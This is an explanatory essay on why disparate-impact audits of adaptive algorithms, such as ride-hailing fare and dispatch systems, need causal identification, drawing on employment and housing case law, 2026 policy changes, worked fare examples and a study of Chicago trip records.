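# Why Disparate-Impact Audits of Adaptive AI Systems Need Causal Identification

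## Disparate-impact audits and systems that respond to their market

A disparate-impact audit examines whether a practice that is neutral on its face leaves a protected group, such as people of one race or sex, worse off than others. US courts and agencies developed the idea for practices such as hiring tests, which stay the same from one applicant to the next. Auditors now apply it to software that sets prices, ranks job applicants, delivers advertisements and values houses, much of which changes its behaviour in response to its surroundings.

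In a hypothetical city, a ride-hailing company's passengers pay an average of $17 a trip in Riverside, where most residents are Black, and $13 in Hillside, where most are white. An algorithm sets every fare, and fares change from minute to minute. A city official with the receipts can easily calculate the $4 outcome gap, which is the difference in average outcome between two groups, whatever its cause. But the official cannot tell from the receipts why the gap exists. The algorithm may charge Riverside more under the same conditions, Riverside may have fewer drivers when its residents travel, or the algorithm's own earlier decisions may have reduced the number of drivers there. The remedy depends on the cause, which nobody outside the company can determine.

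### Treatment, impact and the three steps of a case

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people less favourably because of their race, sex or another protected trait, and a plaintiff normally has to prove intent. Disparate impact means that a practice that is neutral on its face produces a worse outcome for a protected group, whatever the intent. In the leading case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because it read Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law on employment discrimination, as covering the consequences of employment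 practices as well as the motives behind them.

The distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact matters a good deal for software, which has no motives to prove. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening platform and was rejected every time. In July 2024, a federal judge dismissed his disparate-treatment claim for lack of evidence of intent but allowed his disparate-impact claims to proceed, according to *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights.

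A disparate-impact case under Title VII has three steps, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sets out in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice of the employer causes a disparity. The employer may then justify the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that would do less harm.

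Housing law has had a similar sequence, and a tenant-screening case shows how its steps apply to an algorithm. SafeRent Solutions sold landlords a score that did not properly account for housing vouchers, although the vouchers covered roughly 73 per cent of the rent. This practice made voucher holders look poorer than they were, and it created a disparity because Black and Hispanic renters are overrepresented among them. SafeRent would have had to show that the omission served a real business need, and the plaintiffs could have offered the obvious alternative of a score that counts the voucher. The company settled for almost $2.3 million, so no court made a final ruling on these questions.

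Federal agencies are moving away from the disparate-impact test. The same opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, dated June 9, 2026, argues that Title VII reaches only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the statute, are unconstitutional. The opinion gives the administration's reading but lacks the force of law, so employers can still face liability for disparate impact, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The EEOC has since sent a proposal to withdraw the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau struck the test from its main anti-discrimination regulation,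 effective July 21, 2026, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains. In housing, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed in January 2026 to drop its own rules and leave the test to the courts, a plan that Lehman (2026) examines in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*.

The measurement problem remains, and if anything a narrower doctrine makes it more acute. The first step already requires proof that the practice "causes" the disparity, and the opinion would have courts demand stricter proof that the practice itself, and no outside factor, produced it.

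### The usual statistics

Most audits begin by comparing rates. The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), a guidance document on algorithms in hiring, gives the example of 80 White and 40 Black applicants who take a personality test scored by an algorithm. Of these, 48 White and 12 Black applicants advance.

- Selection rates: 48/80 = 60% and 12/40 = 30%.
- Selection-rate ratio: 30/60 = 0.50.
- Mean difference: count each applicant as 1 for advancing and 0 for not advancing, and the group means are 0.60 and 0.30, a difference of 0.30, or 30 percentage points.

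Under the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC (1978) adopted jointly with three other federal bodies, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths (0.80) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, another name for disparate impact. A ratio of 0.50 is well below this threshold.

The EEOC calls this a rule of thumb, and the Guidelines qualify it, partly because differences in small samples may be due to chance. In the example, the difference is about 3.1 standard errors, and chance would produce one that large about twice in a thousand tries. Had 6 of 10 White applicants and 3 of 10 Black applicants advanced, the ratio would still be 0.50, but the difference would be only about 1.3 standard errors, and chance could easily account for it. The rule can also miss large differences in failure rates. If 98 per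 cent of one group and 90 per cent of another pass, the ratio of 0.92 satisfies the rule, yet the second group fails five times as often. A selection rate also covers only the people who applied. The Guidelines warn that a smaller difference may still count as adverse impact where the employer's conduct has discouraged one group from applying. The same problem arises with prices, because a file of completed trips leaves out everyone who saw the fare and decided not to ride.

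Fares involve no selection, so the four-fifths rule does not directly apply to them. The natural statistic is the mean difference, which is $4 in the Riverside case.

Computer scientists turned the employment rule into a formula. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, define a data set as having disparate impact when

Pr(selected | protected group) / Pr(selected | majority group) ≤ 0.8.

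The paper then ties this ratio to how accurately someone could guess a person's group from the other information in the data. In the personality-test example, guessing "White" for everyone who advanced and "Black" for everyone who did not is wrong for 30 per cent of the Black applicants and 40 per cent of the White ones. The average error is 35 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. The paper proves that any selection rule that selects a share β of the protected group and breaches the four-fifths threshold yields a guess with an average error of at most 1/2 − β/8. When β is 0.30, this limit is 46.25 per cent. So if every guess based on the available attributes has a higher average error than that, no rule that uses those attributes and selects 30 per cent of the protected group can breach the threshold.

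This result is attractive to outsiders because it requires only the data, not access to the algorithm. But in a segregated city, the pickup point alone predicts race rather well, so hardly any location-based fare system could earn the certificate, whatever the reasons for its prices. The guarantee also holds only for one fixed data set, whereas a pricing system produces a new one every hour.

### Two ways of adapting

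An adaptive system is one whose outputs change because its inputs reflect live conditions, because the model itself has changed through learning since deployment, or both.

In its simplest form, surge pricing applies fixed rules to changing market conditions, meaning the circumstances the algorithm responds to, such as demand and the number of drivers nearby. Suppose a ride-hailing company charges $10 for a standard trip when drivers are plentiful and $20 when they are scarce. The same code runs on Tuesday morning and Friday night, so any difference in price comes from market conditions.

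Other systems update their own rules from data. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights gives the example of predictive policing. A model forecasts crime in an area, commanders send officers there, and the arrests those officers make go back into the model as new data. The model can then count the extra arrests as extra crime and direct still more officers to the same streets, even if the true crime rate there is no higher than elsewhere.

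The policing example also involves feedback, the process by which an algorithm's outputs change the conditions it later responds to. Feedback does not require learning. Even under a fixed rule, a doubled fare attracts drivers from the next district and puts off some passengers, and both reactions alter the next fare. An auditor therefore cannot keep the market constant by asking the company to freeze its code. A paper test's selection-rate ratio from March is a fair guide to June as long as similar people apply, whereas a fare algorithm's March figure reflects both the code and that month's market.

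### The comparison nobody sees

The receipts from the two districts might break down like this:

| Conditions at the time of the request | Fare in both districts | Share of Hillside requests | Share of Riverside requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers plentiful | $10 | 70% | 30% |
| Drivers scarce | $20 | 30% | 70% |
| Average fare | | $13 | $17 |

The two districts pay the same price under the same conditions. There is therefore no sign of targeting, the part of a gap that arises because an algorithm treats people, places or their proxies differently under the same market conditions. The whole $4 gap comes from differences in how often drivers are scarce, but that finding alone is not enough to clear the algorithm.

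That would be premature. Statisticians define the effect of the algorithm in terms of potential outcomes. Each request has one fare under the company's present system, Y(1), and another that the same passenger would have faced at the same moment under a comparison system, Y(0). The effect on that request is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody observes both fares, because the company ran only one system at that moment. Suppose the comparison system has the same two prices but sends idle drivers out in proportion to each district's population, whereas the present system sends them wherever recent requests have been most numerous. The average of Y(1) in Riverside is $17. The average of Y(0) is unknown, and two ordinary scenarios give different values for it.

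In one scenario, Riverside is remote, and drivers decline trips there whatever the app suggests because they dislike the long drive out without a passenger. Drivers would therefore still be scarce on 70 per cent of requests under the comparison system, so the average of Y(0) is $17 and the algorithm's effect is zero. Remoteness is a confounder, a factor that affects both group membership or location and the outcome. It kept rents low, which influenced who came to live in Riverside, and it raises fares by keeping drivers away.

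In the other story, high fares have discouraged Riverside passengers from requesting rides, so the present system sends idle drivers elsewhere, which keeps drivers scarce and fares high. The comparison system would bring scarcity down to Hillside's 30 per cent. The average of Y(0) is then $13, and the algorithm accounts for the full $4. Scarcity is now a mediator, a factor on the causal path from the algorithm to the fare. Holding a mediator fixed removes the part of the effect that passes through it, which in this case is the entire effect the auditor is looking for.

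An analyst who compares only requests made under equal driver supply will report an effect of zero in both stories, which is correct in one and off by $4 in the other. More receipts will not help, because a million trips in the same proportions would produce the same table. An effect is identified when only one value is consistent with the data and stated assumptions. At least two values are consistent with these receipts, so the effect is not identified.

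Another kind of information could settle the matter. The company might toss a coin each morning to decide which dispatch system to run. Average fares on the two sets of days would then estimate both potential outcomes, provided that one day's system did not affect where drivers were the next day. Without an experiment, the auditor needs an assumption about why drivers are scarce and some evidence for it. Researchers who have used published trip records to compare fares across Chicago neighbourhoods face the same difficulty.

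### From paired testers to algorithm audits

Social scientists who studied discrimination addressed the problem more directly, by creating the missing comparison themselves. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces the practice to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups and researchers gathered evidence of discrimination that no statute yet prohibited, hoping to persuade people with it. In the 1970s the Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large in-person audits, in which people went through the process of looking for a home so that researchers could see how race affected the way they were treated.

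The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* describes how much work such control could take. For a study published in 1995, Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman recruited 38 testers to bargain at about 150 car dealerships, in pairs that differed by race or sex. The testers were of similar age and education, wore similar clothes, arrived in similar rented cars and followed a script. Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did. Later researchers sent written applications instead of testers. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered over 1,300 job advertisements with fictitious résumés under white- or Black-sounding names, and the white-sounding names drew about 50 per cent more callbacks.

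Because the researchers chose which name went on which résumé, they could attribute the difference to the name. But that control limits what such studies can test. *Testing discrimination in practice* argues that they mostly test whether a decision-maker reacts directly to a signal of race. If a dealer penalises a way of dressing that is more common among Black customers, a test in which everybody dresses alike would miss it, which is the mediator problem again. These studies are even less suited to detecting disparate impact. Two testers who differed only in race, with the same voucher and credit history, would presumably have received the same score from SafeRent, and the test would have missed the harm to Black renters as a group. Audit studies also tend to capture a single moment. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring, of which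 only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer.

Researchers who study software still call their work auditing, but often they don't run an experiment. Vecchione and colleagues observe that "audit" now covers almost any empirical study of an algorithm. Some audits are still experiments, with programs that impersonate users and vary one detail at a time. Many are observational, meaning that the researcher records what the system did to real people without manipulating anything. The news organisation The Markup, for example, had a panel of volunteers install a browser that logged what Facebook and YouTube showed them. Researchers have shifted to observation in large part because outsiders can seldom see the steps inside a commercial system, let alone alter them. Unlike paired testing, observational audits measure outcomes for the actual population, which is the population a disparate-impact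 claim is about. But the people in the data differ in where they live, when they travel and what they ask for, and researchers have not matched them as they would match paired testers.

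## Deciding which effect the audit must find

An auditor working from records of real trips or advertisements compares people who differ in several ways at once, so they must decide beforehand which differences to attribute to the algorithm. At least four numbers could be called "the disparate impact" of a fare system. They can differ widely in the same city, and a court, a legislature and a company's engineers may each need a different one.

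### Four quantities

For a ride-hailing fare, write

Y = f(X, M),

where Y is the price per mile, X describes the request and the person making it, M stands for market conditions at that moment, and f is the company's pricing rule. In an adaptive system, M depends partly on what the system did earlier:

M(t) = g(W(t), outputs before t).

W covers circumstances outside the company's control, such as the weather, the road network and where drivers live. The outputs include dispatch instructions as well as fares, because both move cars around the city. The function g describes how the market responds, which the company didn't write and may not know.

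To compare District A with District B, let f_A(m) be the price per mile in A under conditions m, and let p_A(m) be the share of A's requests that arrive under those conditions. Define f_B(m) and p_B(m) the same way, and assume the trips are otherwise alike.

- Outcome gap = Σ p_A(m) f_A(m) − Σ p_B(m) f_B(m). This is the difference between the two average prices.
- Targeting = Σ p_A(m) [f_A(m) − f_B(m)]. This is what A's passengers pay beyond what B's price list would charge them under the same conditions.
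- Conditions part = Σ [p_A(m) − p_B(m)] f_B(m). This is the extra cost, at B's prices, of facing A's market instead of B's.
- Replacement effect = outcome gap under the present system − outcome gap under a named alternative.

Targeting and the conditions part always add up to the outcome gap. The replacement effect compares two whole systems, so it need not be a portion of that gap. It exceeds the gap if the alternative would leave A paying less than B, and it is negative if the alternative would be worse for A.

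### Three worlds with the same averages

Suppose a city publishes average prices of $2.60 a mile in District A, where most residents are Black, and $2.20 in District B, where most are white. Any one of three different companies could have produced these figures.

In World 1, everybody pays $2 a mile in a slack market, when drivers are plentiful, and $3 in a tight one. The market is tight for 60 per cent of requests in A and 20 per cent in B, so the average price is 0.6 × $3 + 0.4 × $2 = $2.60 in A and 0.2 × $3 + 0.8 × $2 = $2.20 in B. In World 2, prices don't depend on the market. The company charges a flat $2.20 in B and adds $0.40 in A. In World 3, riders in A pay slightly more than riders in B in both slack and tight markets, and they also face tight markets more often.

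| | World 1: scarcity | World 2: markup | World 3: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's price, slack / tight | $2.00 / $3.00 | $2.60 / $2.60 | $2.10 / $3.10 |
| B's price, slack / tight | $2.00 / $3.00 | $2.20 / $2.20 | $2.00 / $3.00 |
| Share of requests in tight markets, A / B | 60% / 20% | irrelevant | 50% / 20% |
| Average price, A / B | $2.60 / $2.20 | $2.60 / $2.20 | $2.60 / $2.20 |
| Targeting | $0 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
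| Conditions part | $0.40 | $0 | $0.30 |

An auditor cannot distinguish these worlds using only the published averages, but could do so with a record of driver supply at each request. Comparing prices in the two districts at equal supply would show no difference in World 1, a difference of $0.40 in World 2 and a difference of $0.10 in World 3.

When a markup varies with the market, the split depends on whose market conditions are used as weights. In a version of World 3, A pays $2.00 in slack markets and $3.20 in tight ones, and still faces tight markets half the time, so A's average is again $2.60. Targeting is $0.10 when weighted by A's conditions, because half of A's requests carry an extra $0.20, but only $0.04 when weighted by B's.

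In *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua set out the standard causal versions of these parts. The natural direct effect changes a person's group but keeps the mediators at the values they would take for the comparison group. The natural indirect effect changes only the mediators. With B as the comparison group, and nothing else differing between the districts, the direct effect is $0.04 and the indirect effect is $0.30. The remaining $0.06 of the gap belongs to neither, because A's markup occurs in tight markets and A has more of them. Weighting the markup by A's market conditions instead of B's would raise the direct effect to $0.10. An auditor should choose the weighting before seeing the results, since a company will prefer $0.04 and a plaintiff $0.10.

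### When the platform made the market tight

Suppose that the platform itself causes much of the scarcity in World 1. Its dispatch software sends idle drivers wherever recent trips have earned the most per hour, which draws them out of A. The named alternative sends drivers out in proportion to the number of people who open the app. Under that alternative, A would be tight for 30 per cent of requests and B for 25 per cent. A would average $2.30 and B $2.25, so the gap would fall from $0.40 to $0.05, a replacement effect of $0.35.

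Driver scarcity is a mediator here, as it was in the second Riverside story. An auditor who subtracts the conditions part, or controls for driver supply in a regression, leaves out the $0.35 effect that the dispatch software has on the fare through driver supply.

Better records of M do not solve this, because the auditor would still not know g. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) shows that statistical measures alone cannot distinguish the causal mechanisms behind a disparity, even with unlimited data.

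The market's response also affects what a repair can achieve. Suppose the company in World 3 removes its $0.10 markup. Cheaper rides in A attract more requests, so A is tight 55 per cent of the time instead of 50. Its average falls only to $2.55, and the gap narrows by $0.05 rather than the full $0.10.

The causal diagrams that Binkyte and colleagues use are acyclic, which means that no variable can cause itself, even indirectly. The auditor has to unroll the loop over time, so that the fare at 8:00 affects the number of drivers at 8:10, which affects the fare at 8:10. The auditor therefore also has to specify how long an alternative lasts. If the company switched dispatch rules for ten minutes, most drivers would still be where the old rule had put them, and the measured effect would be close to zero. After a month, drivers might have changed where they wait for work.

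An audit can also mislead if it measures the wrong outcome. A flat price of $2.40 everywhere would, by definition, close the fare gap. But if drivers stayed away from A, its residents would pay less per mile but wait longer for a car or not get one. A complete statement of the effect includes the outcome, the people, the alternative and the period.

### Tracing a disparity to a practice

Title VII requires a plaintiff to identify "a particular employment practice" that causes the disparity. This requirement has defeated large cases. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court found no common practice behind the pay and promotion decisions that thousands of store managers made at their own discretion. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that software removes this obstacle because an algorithm applies one specified process to everybody. They cite Derek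 Mobley's case against Workday, in which the court in May 2025 called the company's recommendation system a "unified policy".

That may well be right for a hiring screen. A ride-hailing platform has at least a pricing rule and a dispatch rule, and perhaps a driver bonus scheme, and each could be the particular practice. Kim and Eisler themselves observe that applicants who suspect an algorithm usually cannot see what each program in a chain does. If the dispatch rule made district A tight, a plaintiff who attacks the pricing rule will find that both districts have the same price list, which helps the defence.

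In the leading housing case, *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but required "robust causality", so that defendants would not be liable for "racial disparities they did not create". *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) explains that plaintiffs must therefore trace the disparity to a specific policy. The replacement effect is the natural measure of the disparity a company created, which is the part of the gap that would not have arisen had the company done something else.

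A company can still be liable for a disparity that arises from an inequality it "did not create". Duke Power had not created North Carolina's unequal schools, which, as Bains recounts in the Leadership Conference's report, were the reason Black applicants graduated at much lower rates. But the company's diploma requirement turned an inequality in schooling into an inequality in jobs, and the Court held it liable. A court could view surge pricing in the same way. Suppose drivers avoid A for reasons that have nothing to do with the platform. The $1 surcharge still turns their absence into a higher average fare. The replacement effect is $0.40 measured against a flat price and zero measured against a different dispatch rule, which by assumption would not bring the drivers back. Both figures are correct. The company would presumably reply that the surcharge brings drivers onto the road, but that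 is an argument about business necessity, and in making it the company would concede that the surcharge raises the average fare.

Choosing a baseline is hardly a difficulty for a paper test or a diploma requirement. If Duke Power had dropped its diploma requirement, nobody would have failed to meet it, so the gap in pass rates was the requirement's effect. Fares have no equivalent baseline, because every ride has a price. The auditor has to name another pricing or dispatch system for comparison, preferably one that a court might order. The less harmful alternative that a plaintiff offers at the third step of a case can also serve as the baseline for showing causation.

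In employment cases, according to Bains, courts compare the people selected with those who were qualified and available for the job, not with the general population. For fares, the equivalent group would be everyone who wanted a ride at the time, including people who decided against one because of the price.

### The algorithm against the people it replaced

Binkyte and colleagues propose using the human decisions that came before the system as an alternative, which suits many hiring and lending systems. Lawyers commonly test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened without some factor, which in discrimination cases is usually a protected trait or a stand-in for one. In *Cook v. HSBC*, a credit-scoring dispute, the test would be whether the same applicants would have received loans if the system had ignored where they lived.

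Binkyte and colleagues see courts moving towards another version, in which the factor is the algorithm itself. Their main examples come from criminal law. *Loomis* concerned COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, and *Pickett* concerned a program that matches DNA samples. Defendants wanted to trace how inputs led to outputs, but experts in *Pickett* testified that reverse-engineering the program would take up to eight and a half years. Considering whether the decision would have been the same without the software is more practical.

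Their measure compares two total effects. Write S for the protected trait, Y for the human decision and Ŷ for the algorithm's. The total effect on the human decision is

TE(Y) = P(Y = 1 | do(S = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(S = 0)),

where do(S = 1) means setting the trait to 1 for everyone and letting all its consequences follow. TE(Ŷ) is the same quantity for the algorithm, and the difference, TE(Ŷ) − TE(Y), is the algorithm's contribution. If the two effects are equal, the algorithm has replicated the old disparity. A larger effect in the same direction counts as amplification, a smaller one as mitigation, and one with the opposite sign as reversal. An algorithm may also remove a disparity altogether or introduce one that the human decisions lacked.

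They test this on simulated hiring data, with political affiliation as the trait. The simulated employer hires 28.9 per cent of liberals and 37.3 per cent of conservatives, but the total effect of being liberal on the human decisions is slightly positive, at 0.0265, because most of the raw gap comes from socioeconomic status, which is a confounder here. An algorithm that relies mainly on where applicants live has a total effect of −0.0842. Being liberal therefore raises the chance of a job by about 3 percentage points under the human decisions and lowers it by about 8 under the algorithm. Measuring these effects doesn't require examining the model's internals. The predictor labelled "fair" has an effect of 0.0811, which counts as amplification. The categories describe only the size and direction of a change, so people must judge separately whether it is welcome.

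The proposal has two weaknesses when applied to an adaptive market. First, there is often no human decision to compare with the algorithm's. No dispatcher ever priced the platform's Friday-night trips, and the nearest substitute is probably a taxi meter. Second, the algorithm can change the market conditions it responds to. In the simulation, an applicant's address and community service depend on political affiliation but not on whether a human or an algorithm makes the decision. A platform's dispatch rule, however, changes where the drivers are. Fares from before the platform arrived therefore come from a different market, and an auditor who wants to use them as a benchmark has to estimate what today's market would look like without the platform.

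### Which causal paths a business may defend

The company may still justify an effect that the auditor finds. Plečko and Bareinboim treat business necessity as a choice of which causal paths are justified. In their example, a study of graduate applications to Berkeley found a 14 per cent difference in admission rates in favour of men. Part of the difference could come from gender directly affecting the decision, which would be unlawful. Another part could come through the department each student chose, since departments differ in how many applicants they accept, and a university might defend that part. Disparate impact is then the part of the difference that comes through paths business necessity does not cover.

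Binkyte and colleagues cite the same admissions data as a case of confounding. Plečko and Bareinboim's description is better, because gender can influence which department a student applies to, but the choice of department cannot influence gender. The label matters because a mediator's contribution has to be justified as part of the causal effect, whereas a confounder's contribution is excluded from it. A company therefore has an interest in describing driver scarcity as a confounder.

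Binkyte and colleagues distinguish proxy variables, such as a home address in hiring, from explaining variables, such as a record of community service that an employer may reasonably value. Under their rule, a single explaining variable anywhere on a causal path makes the disparity along the whole path acceptable. This seems far too generous for a platform. In the dispatch example, the path runs from district to dispatch to scarcity to fare. Scarcity is a legitimate reason for a higher price, so the whole path would count as acceptable, including the dispatch rule that caused the scarcity. It would be safer to require a separate justification for each link that the company controls.

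### Limits on personalised pricing

Two states have recently passed laws that depend on targeting, although neither uses the term. The Maryland General Assembly's *Protection From Predatory Pricing Act* (2026) took effect on October 1 and covers large food retailers and delivery services. According to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026), these businesses may not use personal data to set a higher price for food exempt from sales tax. They may still charge different prices because of differences in cost, or in supply or demand between locations.

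If the three worlds involved grocery deliveries, the exemption for supply and demand would cover World 1. The markup in World 2 would probably be illegal if the company applied it by looking up customers' home addresses, unless A cost more to serve. In World 3, the company would defend the entire $0.40 as supply and demand, and the attorney general would have to isolate the $0.10. The exemption as summarised does not exclude scarcity that the seller caused, so the dispatch version of World 1 might well be lawful.

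The Maryland act also has an effects test, but it is narrow. A business may not use protected-class data if doing so has the effect of denying a consumer an advantage that others receive. The test does not cover a neutral rule that makes no use of such data, however unequal the results. Consumers cannot sue under the act, and the attorney general must give a business 45 days to correct a violation before taking enforcement action.

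Connecticut became the second state with such a law when its governor signed HB 5563 in June 2026, according to Consumer Reports, which welcomed the law but objected to its remaining loopholes. The pricing provisions take effect on July 1, 2027. According to the Connecticut OLR's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026), an April version exempted "justifiable" differences in cost and "justifiable temporal differences", including price movements that follow supply and demand. Legislators later replaced the section with substantially similar provisions, according to a May analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). The April wording is stricter than Maryland's in one respect. It exempts prices that vary over time but does not mention supply and demand between places, so a standing markup in A would need a justification based on cost. The word "justifiable" might also leave room to argue about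 scarcity that the seller created.

### Disparate-impact law in late 2026

Neither pricing law replaces the general doctrine, which the federal government is abandoning. The retreat in employment, lending and housing rules follows an executive order of April 2025 that told agencies to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible. In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded the disparate-impact provisions of its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers recipients of federal money. Private plaintiffs cannot take over enforcement because, as Banks and colleagues explain, the Supreme Court decided in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that only agencies may enforce such claims under Title VI. On June 12, 2026, three days after its opinion on Title VII, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded in another opinion that the Equal Credit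 Opportunity Act creates no disparate-impact liability.

The statutes themselves have not changed. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court's reading of the Fair Housing Act still stands. Banks and colleagues see a longer-term danger in the Court's view that the Constitution requires colour-blindness, which could lead it to strike down laws that require or even permit a response to unequal outcomes.

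States have their own disparate-impact statutes, and some have added rules for AI. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, list several. Illinois protects employees from AI-related discrimination, New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools, and Colorado's 2024 act, as passed, required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. According to Bains, a December 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to argue that existing federal law overrides state rules on AI.

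For auditors, this means that private plaintiffs and state officials will do more of the work, and the defendants they face can cite the Justice Department's call for stricter proof of causation.

### Whether a disparity needs a cause

Kim and Eisler would consider much of this unnecessary. They argue that disparate impact concerns outcomes, not mechanisms. Courts developed it to police human decisions, whose reasoning nobody could inspect. Software is easier to examine because it applies the same criteria every time and investigators can rerun it under controlled conditions. A plaintiff need only run the model on a population, break down the results by race and apply a standard significance test. Kim and Eisler cite a study that did this with well-known language models and some 361,000 résumés, and found consistent racial and gender disparities. It would be odd to demand a fuller explanation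 from people harmed by software than the Court demanded in *Griggs*.

They are right that nobody needs to explain a model's internal workings. An auditor can also estimate the replacement effect while treating the system as a black box. Their test works well for a program that scores each résumé separately, because one applicant's score does not alter the next applicant's résumé.

A fare algorithm needs M as an input. The analyst can use the driver numbers in the company's log, but the present system helped to produce those numbers. By running the code again, the analyst recovers f perfectly but learns nothing about g. In World 1, the rerun would reproduce the $0.40 gap and the identical price lists, but it would not show whether dispatch or geography had emptied A of drivers. Kim and Eisler describe a trained model as a settled function with fixed weights. This may be true of the pricing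 rule, but the market keeps changing in response to it.

Even under a doctrine about outcomes, the plaintiff must show that a practice *produces* the disparity, and Kim and Eisler themselves quote the "robust causality" passage from *Inclusive Communities*. One of their proposed reforms would make companies report outcomes by protected group. The reports would reveal many hidden disparities, but they would contain the same $2.60 and $2.20 in all three worlds.

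Even if a court readily finds liability, the choice of remedy raises the same issue. Chien and colleagues reviewed 15 American enforcement actions over algorithmic discrimination and found that current fairness metrics deal poorly with causality, especially when a court orders a company to repair its system. An order to remove the markup would close the fare gap in World 2 but do nothing in World 1, where there is no markup. In World 1, an order to cap surge prices might close the gap but leave A with even fewer drivers.

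## Comparing neighbourhoods in published trip records

Outsiders who want to compare fares across a city usually have to rely on the records it publishes. Chicago requires ride-hailing companies to report the fare for each trip. Pandey and Caliskan (2020) analysed these records in *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms* and found higher fares per mile in neighbourhoods with more non-white residents and more poverty. Several quite different pricing systems could have produced this pattern.

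### How the audit worked

The file covered 100.7 million trips from November 2018 to September 2019. Pandey and Caliskan removed shared rides, which the companies price differently, and records with missing data, leaving about 68 million trips. The records contain nothing about the passengers, so the audit compares neighbourhoods. Most records list a pickup and a drop-off census tract, an area of roughly 1,200 to 8,000 residents, and a federal survey gives each tract's demographic make-up.

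For each of 1,159 tracts, they averaged the fare per mile over the trips that began there and, separately, over the trips that ended there. They then took one attribute, such as the non-white share of residents, and split the tracts into two groups at a threshold t. The difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations, is a statistic called Cohen's d:

d(t) = (mean fare per mile in tracts below t − mean fare per mile in tracts above t) / standard deviation of fare per mile.

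Suppose tracts that are less than 20 per cent non-white average $2.60 a mile, the others average $2.75, and the standard deviation is $0.50. Then d is −0.15/0.50 = −0.30.

Because any single threshold is arbitrary, Pandey and Caliskan moved t from the lowest observed value to the highest and combined the results with a random-effects model, a method that medical researchers use to pool separate studies. The combined figure is a weighted average:

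combined d = Σ w(t) d(t) / Σ w(t), where w(t) = 1 / (v + v(t)).

Here v is the variance of d across all the thresholds, and v(t) is the sampling variance at one threshold. The sampling variance is larger when one of the two groups has few tracts, so uneven splits get less weight. In one of the paper's charts, d is about −1.10 when the threshold is 5 per cent non-white, −0.30 at 20 per cent and −0.15 at 60 per cent, a good deal of variation that the combined figure does not show.

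Each threshold sorts the same tracts again, so the thresholds are not separate studies. Pandey and Caliskan compared each result with 1,000 random groupings of tracts instead of relying on the model's standard errors. That test still treats neighbouring tracts as unrelated, although they share drivers and traffic, so the p-values are probably too small. Each tract also counts equally in the group averages, however many trips it has. Majority non-white neighbourhoods account for only 14 per cent of the trips.

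### Reading the effect sizes

The abstract reports combined effect sizes of −0.32 for the non-white share, −0.28 for poverty, 0.69 for age and 0.24 for education. Because d subtracts fares in tracts above the threshold from fares in tracts below it, the negative values mean that fares are higher in neighbourhoods with more non-white residents or more poverty. Age is measured as the share of residents over 40 and education as the share with a high-school education or less, so the positive values mean that fares are higher in neighbourhoods with fewer residents over 40 and in better-educated neighbourhoods.

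This convention is easy to misread. Lu (2020), in *Uber and Lyft pricing algorithms charge more in non-white areas*, reported higher prices where educational attainment was lower, which is the reverse of the actual relationship. The local news site Block Club Chicago made the same mistake.

The first three figures in the abstract are for drop-offs and the fourth is for pickups. The fuller results are less uniform:

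| Share of tract residents | Fare per mile, pickup | Fare per mile, drop-off | Seconds per mile, drop-off | Taxi fare per mile, drop-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white | −0.22 | −0.32 | −0.31 | 0.07* |
| Below the poverty line | −0.19 | −0.28 | −0.25 | 0.05* |
| Over 40 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| High-school education or less | 0.24 | 0.15* | 0.08* | 0.41 |

*p-value above 0.05.

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The racial difference is therefore fairly small, and age has a much stronger association with fares than race does. The drop-off result for race is more robust than the pickup result. When Pandey and Caliskan recalculated the results with the lowest population estimates that the survey's margin of error allows, the drop-off figure was still −0.29, but the pickup figure shrank to −0.13, with a p-value of 0.20.

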